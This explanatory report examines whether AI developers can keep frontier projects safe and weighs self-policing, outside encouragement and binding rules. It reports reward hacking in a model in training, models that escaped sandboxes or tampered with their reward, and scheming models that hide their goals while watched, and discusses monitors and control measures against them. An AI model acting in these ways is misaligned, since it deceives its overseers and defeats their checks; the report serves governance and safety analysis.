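# Whether AI developers can keep their own projects safe, and what outside organisations can do about it

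## What developers do to keep their own projects safe, and who is involved from outside

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models, the large programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others build the most capable ones. A team inside each company decides what to train a model on, which computers it can access, which tests to run and when to release it to customers. Outsiders see little of this while it happens. The harms people worry about include a model helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and a model working against the people running it.

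An internal safety practice is anything a developer chooses to do to prevent such harm. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and describes it as voluntary. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. People disagree about whether these practices are enough and what outsiders can add.

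### From training to release

In February 2026 Anthropic was training a model, Claude Mythos Preview, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks in artificial environments and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. A known weakness of this method is reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score without doing the task. Staff saw signs of this when the model left notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added many disclaimers to collect a reward for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model from before it learned the habit, and changed the environments. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system that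 vets them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and put those back into use only after repairing them.

The safety practice at this stage is to monitor the training itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model covers checks on the environments and the training data, and trials in which testers try to defeat the monitoring. Somebody at Anthropic had the authority to discard three days of work and hold up a month of changes, but the company does not name the person or committee in its account.

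OpenAI relies partly on technical controls to stop unsafe work. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet, and that research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that no reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced) should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI's goal is for this documentation to be a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but it concedes that AI may not allow the same rigour.

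Next the developer's own staff use the model, often as an agent that carries out long computer tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal use and two kinds of control afterwards. Monitors check records of what agents have done, so they can only report harm after it happens. Other controls act beforehand: sandboxes (isolated computing environments), reviews of code changes, and classifiers (programs that judge an action and can block it). After incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Withdrawing the model from staff use is presumably still a decision for management. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar scheme for this stage, with close monitoring and tests of alignment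 (whether a model pursues what its makers intend).

The next stage is release, which brings the tests for dangerous abilities that most people associate with AI safety. Mythos Preview went to organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes its successor, which came out in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and passes questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

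Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September update, version 5.1, describes a review that informed the company's own decision to release a model. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept its existing biological safeguards. It also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm, from very low to low, and released the model.

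A test result can also mean that a developer has to strengthen its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model.

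As in any company, the chief executive and, above them, the board have the final say over a release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies have agreed to have an independent board committee oversee their controls and see that staff fix problems. This does not explicitly give the committee the power to halt a run.

### Why danger can arise before release

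In January 2025, when many safety frameworks centred on testing before release, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that a check at that point can come too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares AI models with ordinary products such as cars. Crash tests before sale make sense because cars mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and use it without any safeguards. Employees could secretly use it for their own ends. The model itself, working as an agent, could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers, possibly even during training.

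METR also pointed out that a company can end the risk from internal use by having staff stop using a model, and the risk from malicious customers by withdrawing it from the public. Once the weights exist, though, thieves can take them even if no one ever trains or runs the model again. So METR asked developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights before building anything stronger, and monitor internal use. It also wanted them to disclose their policies on these measures and protect whistleblowers. It still wanted them to test models before release, which it considered probably necessary but not sufficient.

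The danger from the model itself looks less speculative now than it may have in early 2025. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the computer systems, and Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the bad environments, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. It does show that faulty training can produce this behaviour without a thief or malicious customer. By July 2026, OpenAI had also disclosed a real case in which models used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation.

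### What "reliably" means

If danger can arise at any stage, a developer has to be careful at every stage, and being careful most of the time protects less than it seems to. Anthropic says that evaluators run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times. If a safeguard has a 99.9% chance of working in each run, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure over 5,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%.

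In this report, a developer is reliable if it keeps its projects safe under deadline pressure, over years, and in a way that others can confirm.

Pressure can weaken safety even when no executive overrules an engineer and nobody chooses to be careless. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. The month's freeze was a choice, and it took time. Safeguards also use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that accepts this overhead in a quiet month may be less willing to when a rival is about to release.

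Developers' safety rules change over time. Anthropic brought three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Revisions may well improve a policy in such a fast-changing field, but anyone checking whether the company kept its promises first has to establish which version applied at the time.

A developer needs outsiders to confirm that its projects are safe. In the foreword to Anthropic's public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026), Daniela Amodei wrote of the company's progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." A developer might be perfectly safe without anyone outside being able to tell, which is not much use to the public or to a rival wondering whether it can risk being careful.

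### Who is involved from outside

An outside body is any organisation other than the developer that tries to influence the safety of the developer's projects. The powers of these bodies vary greatly, and are easiest to follow from weakest to strongest.

An adviser can only persuade, as METR did in January 2025. A standards organisation sets out what good management involves, and a company can then seek a certificate. Anthropic holds one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the company's management system, not how dangerous a particular model is.

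Outside testers examine the model, while auditors check whether the company's controls exist and work. A model could pass every test while the monitors meant to watch it were switched off. Testers include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, whose tests of version 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's own view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. Some recent work is closer to auditing. METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using a nonpublic document that included an internal review and some monitoring results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Unless a law gives them access, testers and auditors need the developer's permission to examine unreleased models.

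Raters publish grades that compare developers, usually based on what the developers disclose, and rely on customers, employees and journalists to care about the grades. Insurers can influence developers more directly, by charging more or refusing cover where controls look weak.

Investigators come in after something has gone wrong. Some are invited, as when Anthropic planned an independent review by METR of its summer incidents, while a public investigator may have the legal power to demand records. Finally, legislatures, regulators and courts can compel developers to act. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden in automated calls to voters. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 telephone law. Wildeford also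 points out that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a practice that developers adopted voluntarily can become a standard that a court holds them to.

Governments do not always use their strongest powers. In mid-2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a review of frontier models, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with the companies. PPC Land reported that the signed text gave the government 30 days for a review, down from the 90 proposed in an earlier draft. That June the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, and Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. Although such a request is not an order, it carries more weight than a nonprofit's advice.

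### Voluntary commitments and three positions

Most of what developers have promised governments so far is voluntary. These are public commitments about safety that no law requires and that no authority can punish a company simply for breaking. In July 2023 the White House secured the first joint set from seven companies, which promised, among other things, to test their models before release. At the Seoul summit in 2024 a larger group promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies later did. Wildeford counted several published around the Paris summit of February 2025, including those from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. Trump described the accord as morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive,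 Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Wildeford considers such promises a normal stage on the way to law, citing the airlines, whose voluntary standards later formed the basis of federal rules, but doubts that AI will leave as much time.

There are three camps on what should come next. The first holds that a developer's own practices can be enough if the people in charge want to build safely and have the means to do it. The second holds that those practices are enough when outsiders encourage and help developers with tests, standards, advice and public credit for doing well. The third holds that competition penalises any developer that is careful alone, so only binding rules, meaning legal duties with penalties for every developer they cover, will keep projects safe. The same person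 can belong to more than one camp. For example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still defends the hope on which he helped found Anthropic, that good practice spreads because recruits and customers reward it, but he also proposes legislation.

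## The case that a developer's own practices can be enough

The first camp points out that the people training a model are usually the only ones who can stop it going wrong at the time. Anthropic's own staff caught the reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview and discarded the affected training. No regulator took part, and it is hard to see how one could have without staff on site.

Scholars have turned this into an argument about who is best placed to control the risk. In September 2026 the White House also supported self-policing, mostly for other reasons.

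### Knowledge, speed and the cost of accidents

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that critics of self-regulation list the dangers of AI and the failings of AI companies, then propose government regulation without showing that it would work better. Officials may lack technical expertise, struggle to collect and process the information they need, and react slowly. The title refers to the "nirvana fallacy", economists' name for judging a real arrangement against an ideal one. The criticism is fair, because a company's failure to catch a danger doesn't show that an agency would have caught it.

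A law could give officials more access. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that inspectors can enter drug factories, tax authorities can demand financial records and antitrust officials can subpoena commercial secrets. But those powers depend on governments first deciding what companies must do, and they have not worked out whether or how to regulate AI. An inspector with access to an AI company might therefore not know what to look for. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that specialised private bodies should oversee developers, predicts that developers will still know more than those bodies, though the gap would be smaller than with an ordinary regulator.

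Defenders of self-reliance also argue that techniques change too fast for rules. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (ABC News, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. A statute that named a particular test could be out of date before it took effect, whereas Anthropic can revise its own policy within weeks. But Robinson himself calls self-policing "no substitute for hard law". Rapid change is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of law, but a much weaker reason to avoid general duties, such as keeping monitors running and reporting escapes, which need not change with each model. It also gives the developer's own staff less time to find problems.

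Another argument is that even the best law depends on the developer's employees to carry it out. A legislature can require monitoring, but the company's own staff set up the monitors and read the alerts. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) describes the United States as leaning towards "management-based" regulation, in which regulators rely on companies to uphold standards internally. The main risk it describes in this approach is that a few giant firms end up dominating the market. Good internal practice is therefore necessary under any system, but that doesn't make it sufficient, just as most people still see a need for tax inspectors even though taxpayers fill in their own returns.

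One argument is that accidents are bad for business, so developers have an incentive to prevent them. Developers hope to sell the automation of office work to large companies, many of them in regulated industries, and will depend heavily on their reputations to do so, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. "Safety is how trust is earned," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House, according to Basu. Staff can also put pressure on developers by resigning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly quit over fears that the company and its rivals were racing to build systems they could not control. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives called for a slower pace soon afterwards, though the resignation may not have influenced them. Developers also have reason to avoid lawsuits. Constantin (2026),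 in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, noted that from December 9 European rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove the maker was careless.

*Nirvana AI Governance* even says that under enough market pressure companies will reduce risks "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". But it also says that self-regulation works especially well where ordinary users can see the improvement. A bank will notice if its chatbot gives customers wrong answers, but it has no way to notice that thieves could copy the model's weights, or that the model misbehaves only during training.

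Lawsuits have a different weakness, which is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. On money alone, it would refuse to spend $20 billion to remove the risk entirely, even though this would prevent $100 billion of expected damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Liability therefore works best for medium-sized accidents that a company could survive and pay for, and worst for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly about. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers this problem for AI developers alongside others, including safety research that benefits rivals who did not pay for it, a reputation shared by the whole industry, and overconfident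 founders.

Finally, a public promise is hard to abandon. A developer that drops one looks untrustworthy to the public, regulators and its own employees. If it used the promise to sell a product, customers may sue over deceptive advertising, and shareholders in a listed company may say it misled them. Large organisations also find it easier to create a team or procedure than to get rid of one, so a developer may keep a promise even after enthusiasm for it fades.

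Anthropic has shown that a company will sometimes make this sacrifice. Its old Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels, required safeguards for each, and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the new version abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, on the grounds that blindly following such a principle when there are competitors would not make the world safer. Anthropic presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

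### The White House's version

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow down, and asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could discuss how to do it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the idea. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the companies to go ahead without the exemption. He wrote that they were the frontier and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Sacks told Bloomberg that making safe products was a company's basic duty and complained that the companies were using it as a bargaining chip, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He also thought that fears of AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

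Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told AI developers on a podcast, and he advised them to look inward before asking for rules (Times of Oman, 2026, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*). On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

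Much of this is about who should be responsible for safety. Sacks may well be right that developers should be, but they may still be bad at it. Other parts are about growth. Trump promised never to "stifle" a technology bigger than the industrial revolution, and described AI as a race with China that has no second place. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, founders and investors said that the hands-off approach would mean higher profits for companies building AI defence and security systems. These views are not evidence that self-policing works, because someone could hold all of them and still think it works badly.

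The officials also rely on outsiders more than their slogans suggest. Vance wanted to start with competition and existing product liability law, which courts enforce, and build further rules if that failed. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, in IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). Sacks was open to standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were truly independent of the companies, and he doubted whether METR was. The 308-word accord asks each company to work with an external auditor, and adds that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump, Vance and Sacks all prefer self-policing to a new regulator, but none of this is a case for leaving developers with no outside check.

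Developers' own leaders were less sure. Amodei said at the White House that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Altman came closest to the first camp that day, just after OpenAI had held back a new model over safety worries. He told CNBC that the company was pacing itself, which sometimes meant "not training a model", and that it had to work in a way that let it make "very confident safety cases".

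### Four conditions

The analytical argument is better than the political one, but it assumes a lot. The developer must be able to see the danger, want to avoid it, and be able to do so without losing too much. Less careful projects must also not undo the developer's work.

All four have to hold at the same time. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9^4, or about 66%. In practice they are not independent. A company short of money may search less thoroughly for problems that would be expensive to fix, so one failure can cause another.

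A well-meaning developer can't address a danger that nobody has noticed. Anthropic caught the reward hacking in Mythos Preview partly because the model wrote notes where staff could read them. If the model had learned to chase the same rewards without leaving notes, the company might have released it without correcting the behaviour. The argument from inside knowledge is strongest when it concerns noticing dangers, but it only shows that insiders see more than outsiders do, and both may still see too little.

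A developer also has to want to avoid accidents. It might spot a problem, have the money to fix it, and release the model anyway because the profit looks worth it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and said it was crucial that the labs' intentions match the public interest. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares AI firms to banks, which tend to game regulators' stress tests. AI firms might likewise manipulate what they share, or flout safety procedures that get in the way of profit. The cost of accidents is meant to prevent this, but as the liability example shows, it does so least for the largest harms. An optimistic founder might also sincerely want a safe model and wrongly believe that the company already has one.

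Safety measures take time and computing power, and they delay revenue. Losing three days of training does a company little harm, but a pause of several years could finish it as a serious competitor. Most measures fall somewhere between. If a measure would set a developer back too far, the developer will go ahead without it, even if it sees the danger and dislikes it. Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that the company expected shareholders to make such decisions harder. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who will presumably want a return too.

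**Not being undone by others.** If a developer withholds a dangerous model and a rival releases an equally dangerous one six months later, the first developer has kept its own project safe, but the public has gained only six months. That time may be very valuable if people use it to fix vulnerable software. Vance's advice was similar in part: once a dangerous capability is available, build the defences and give them to the companies asking for them. But this helps only against dangers that have a defence, and a tool that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thinks that "race dynamics" are already driving unsafe decisions. If so, rivals also make it harder for a developer to be cautious, which is the main argument for binding rules.

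### Being safe and being able to show it

A further objection applies even to a developer that tries hard on all four counts. Some AI safety researchers hope that developers of very powerful AI will produce high-assurance safety cases, which would have to show auditors that the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent) is very low. One proposed limit is 0.25% over the company's lifetime. The objection is that showing safety to that standard is much harder than probably being safe, and that companies are unlikely to manage it if AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work arrives within about four years.

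A developer's model might have an 80% chance of being harmless, but a high-assurance case requires evidence strong enough to show that it is harmless. A harmless model and a dangerous one may look the same in every available test.

The hardest part is probably scheming, in which a model hides its real goals and behaves well while it thinks people are checking. Suppose everything goes well and, after favourable tests, researchers put the chance of scheming at 3%. Getting the risk of catastrophe from scheming down to 0.25% would take a further twelvefold reduction, which could come from control measures, such as monitors and restricted access, that limit the damage a scheming model can do. Those measures would have to prevent catastrophe in about 92% of the cases where the model was scheming, and the developer would have to show that they do, against a model cleverer than the people who designed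 them. The developer would also have to protect the weights from the best hackers that the most capable states can field. Nobody expects that to be easy, and it could severely slow the company's own work.

Earlier AI systems could help with the research, and on optimistic assumptions they might add the equivalent of six years of work. But most of that work would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases.

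A company that could not make the case would then have to stop, perhaps for years. The objectors doubt that it would, because it would lose its place at the frontier, and its leaders could tell themselves, sometimes correctly, that the world is better off with a careful company in the lead than with whoever would replace it. Altman's talk of "very confident safety cases" is therefore a risky promise, since OpenAI has conceded that AI may not allow such rigour.

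A developer can fall well short of high assurance and still prevent most of the harm. If a model would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe with no safeguards, and ordinary good practice cuts that to 5%, the developer has removed three quarters of the expected harm, even though it hasn't met the 0.25% standard. The argument is stronger for smaller and more frequent harms, such as fraud or minor hacking, because developers can learn from each failure and repair the damage. Altman has defended the broader idea that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*.

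This reply is good for harms that people can recover from, but much weaker for catastrophe. Five developers who each ran an independent 5% risk of catastrophe would together create a risk of 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and most of the people exposed would never have agreed to it. A lower standard also works only if the developer will stop when it can't meet it. The objectors suspect that companies would carry on even if they thought they were imposing a 5% risk every year, and that only a risk nearer 50% would make some of them pause.

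Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether a developer had met the lower standard. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing AI models once they are in use, judged industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. Self-regulation helped with 13 of the 20 mechanisms compared, but it was the only scenario that blocked any. The three it blocked all need a trusted third party to vouch for what a company reports. The result partly follows from the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes independent certifiers. An industry that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors could score better.

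## The case that outsiders should encourage safe practice before they command it

Some people accept that developers must do most of the safety work themselves, but think outsiders can make them more willing and better able to do it. They think outsiders should try persuasion, help and rewards before imposing rules, because people who resent a rule look for ways around it.

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) made this case when few people had studied how to influence AI developers. It addresses the social problem of getting people to use safe designs rather than the technical problem of finding them.

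### Making developers want to build safely

Baum distinguishes two ways of promoting safe AI. Extrinsic measures push developers towards safety whether or not they want it. They can be constraints, such as a law forbidding certain designs, or incentives, such as a fine or a subsidy. Intrinsic measures are meant to make developers want to build safely. Baum thought that earlier research had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones mattered at least as much, partly because people's attitude to a rule can determine whether it works.

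Laws requiring owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although authorities rarely enforce them. A constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because the act would become a protest against government repression of speech. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which summarises Baum's argument, warns that AI regulations could similarly lead researchers to look for ways around them.

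Neither example is strong evidence that AI rules would backfire. The flag example is a guess about a ban that never took effect, and people burn flags to defy someone, which is rarely why engineers skip tests. The dog example may favour early legislation, since the law could have helped make the habit normal. Milder measures can meet resistance too. American environmentalists have long proposed taxes on pollution, partly because they hoped industry would dislike them less than outright limits, but industry has mostly avoided the taxes.

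Baum's main alternative is to change social norms, the shared sense of how people in a field ought to behave. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, argues that persuading many researchers together is often more effective than persuading them one at a time. If most of them think benefiting society is part of the job, more people will work on safe designs and fewer will resist safety policies. Norms can also last, and Baum's examples include those against slavery and racism. Academia's growing acceptance of interdisciplinary research seems a closer match, but that took many years.

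Researchers who openly promote safe AI can help establish norms by forming groups and holding conferences, where newcomers learn what their colleagues expect. A 2017 conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles. According to *Norms for Beneficial A.I* (2019), the signatories include Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and more than 3,800 other researchers and experts. The first principle is that research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017) describes this principle as the source of all the others.

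Outsiders can also find allies among the organisations that pay for AI. Baum suggested car manufacturers and the military, since both want systems that work safely and researchers want their money. A car maker has good reason to push for a reliable driving system, but less reason to care whether thieves could steal the weights of a general model. The military is a more awkward choice. In a survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, respondents reported low trust in national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons.

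Baum wanted people to avoid describing AI development as a race, because a race implies a winner, and a hurried contest might only produce a very unsafe system. Trump describes it this way when he talks of a race with China that has no second place. Baum also wanted campaigners to treat researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and to reassure them that safety does not threaten their jobs. Messages should come from people the researchers respect.

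Finally, Baum proposed getting researchers to state publicly that they care about safety, then reminding them when they act otherwise. This relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with what they have said. To relieve it, researchers may start to behave as they said they would, or come to believe more sincerely in what they said.

### What the psychology supports

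Baum had little research on AI developers to draw on, and borrowed from fields such as environmental protection. An experiment on saving water, published by Dickerson and colleagues in 1992, supports the idea about public statements. Some swimmers at a university pool were asked to sign a poster urging others to take short showers and to answer questions about their own water use. Those who did both then took shorter showers than swimmers who did neither.

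Other studies that Baum cites show that encouragement can backfire. In 2007 Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users used more unless the message also included a smiling face as a sign of approval. A developer whose published safety grade shows that it is more careful than its rivals might relax in the same way. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci found that students who had been paid to solve puzzles spent less of their free time on them after the payments stopped than students who had never been paid. Subsidies for safety might likewise weaken a developer's own wish to be safe.

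All of this evidence concerns individuals making choices that require little sacrifice. A swimmer gives up almost nothing by taking a shorter shower, whereas delaying a model may be a major sacrifice for a company, and executives, directors and investors all have a say in the decision. A company's staff may feel uncomfortable about breaking its word, but the company itself cannot.

Staff have some influence because skilled researchers are scarce. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, once said that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with. Norms can therefore affect a company through the people it hopes to hire and keep. But this influence is limited, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gave Coxon no power to decide on the company's next release.

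People can also relieve dissonance by deciding that the promise was a mistake. Anthropic may have been right to drop some old commitments in February 2026 because of its competitors, but a company that only wanted to escape a promise could give the same reason. A promise also has to be specific before anyone can point out a breach, because somebody who signed up to "beneficial intelligence" can defend almost any project as beneficial.

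### When rival developers cooperate

Even a company full of people who want to be careful has to worry about its competitors. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, studied when companies would be careful despite competing. They mostly treated companies as caring only about profit. They didn't believe this, but they wanted to examine something close to the worst case. They also assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which isn't always true, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

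Under these assumptions, developers face a collective action problem. They would all prefer that everyone be careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Askell and colleagues use a game with two companies to show how to escape this problem. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work and defects if it does not. The companies can still compete on everything else.

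Each company's payoff depends on what both do. It gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will be careful, it should be careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Suppose *a* is 6, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 2. A company then does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust in the rival makes caution the better choice. The table changes one payoff at a time, keeping the earlier changes, and shows how sure a company must be that its rival will be cautious before it does better by being cautious too.

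| Situation | a | b | c | d | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | No level is enough |
| Less to gain from being careless alone | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Above 67% |
| Less to lose from being careful alone | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | Above 50% |
| More to gain if both are careful | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | Above 33% |
| More to lose if both are careless | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | Any above 0% |

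These changes correspond to four of the paper's five factors: low advantage, low exposure, shared upside and shared downside. A fine for cutting corners reduces the advantage of being careless while others are careful. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first. This would reduce exposure, because falling behind would harm that project's rivals less. Customers who pay more for safe products increase the shared upside, and lawsuits against careless companies increase the shared downside. The remaining factor is trust, *p* in the formula, which tends to reinforce itself, as distrust does. A company can earn trust by letting outsiders visit its laboratory or by explaining how it decides what to release.

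Askell and colleagues propose four strategies. One is to correct mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far rivals' interests conflict. For instance, many people in the field learned from research exposing bias in criminal justice software that careless development does harm. Another is to do joint research, for example on shared benchmarks or defences against faked audio and video.

They also recommend more openness. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and gave a few research partners access to study it. Rivals can open up gradually, each revealing a little more as the others do, so that nobody risks much at any step. The last strategy is to add incentives for high safety standards, including public praise or criticism, money, legal penalties and early access to the newest computing hardware.

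Legal penalties are on that list, so the paper is not an argument against rules. It also offers a good argument for them. Drug companies, too, gain from reaching the market quickly, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure together have made safety failures expensive for them.

The game leaves out some complications. A company may be careless without meaning to, because it underestimates a danger, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping to an agreement. But real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and punish betrayal. Askell and colleagues therefore expect a game played only once to make cooperation look harder than it is, though they add that very rapid progress could make AI development more like such a game.

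### A model of reward and punishment

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a longer race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* and asked whether careful developers could make others careful by punishing or rewarding them.

In the game, 100 development teams compete in pairs over many rounds. A safe team pays 1 per round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves faster, say at speed 1.5. Finishing takes 100 rounds at the safe speed. Teams earn a little along the way, but most of the money is in a prize of 10,000 for finishing first, which two teams share if they tie. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Teams tend to copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

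Suppose an unsafe team has a 60% risk of disaster, and ignore the small earnings along the way. Two safe teams share a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 50 each per round. Two unsafe teams finish in two thirds of the time, which would give them 75 each per round, but each has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so they expect 30. An unsafe team racing a safe one would win the whole prize, or 150 per round, so it expects 60 and the safe team gets nothing. A team therefore earns more on average by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe (60 rather than 50) or unsafe (30 rather than 0). Both teams end up unsafe and expect 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by being safe.

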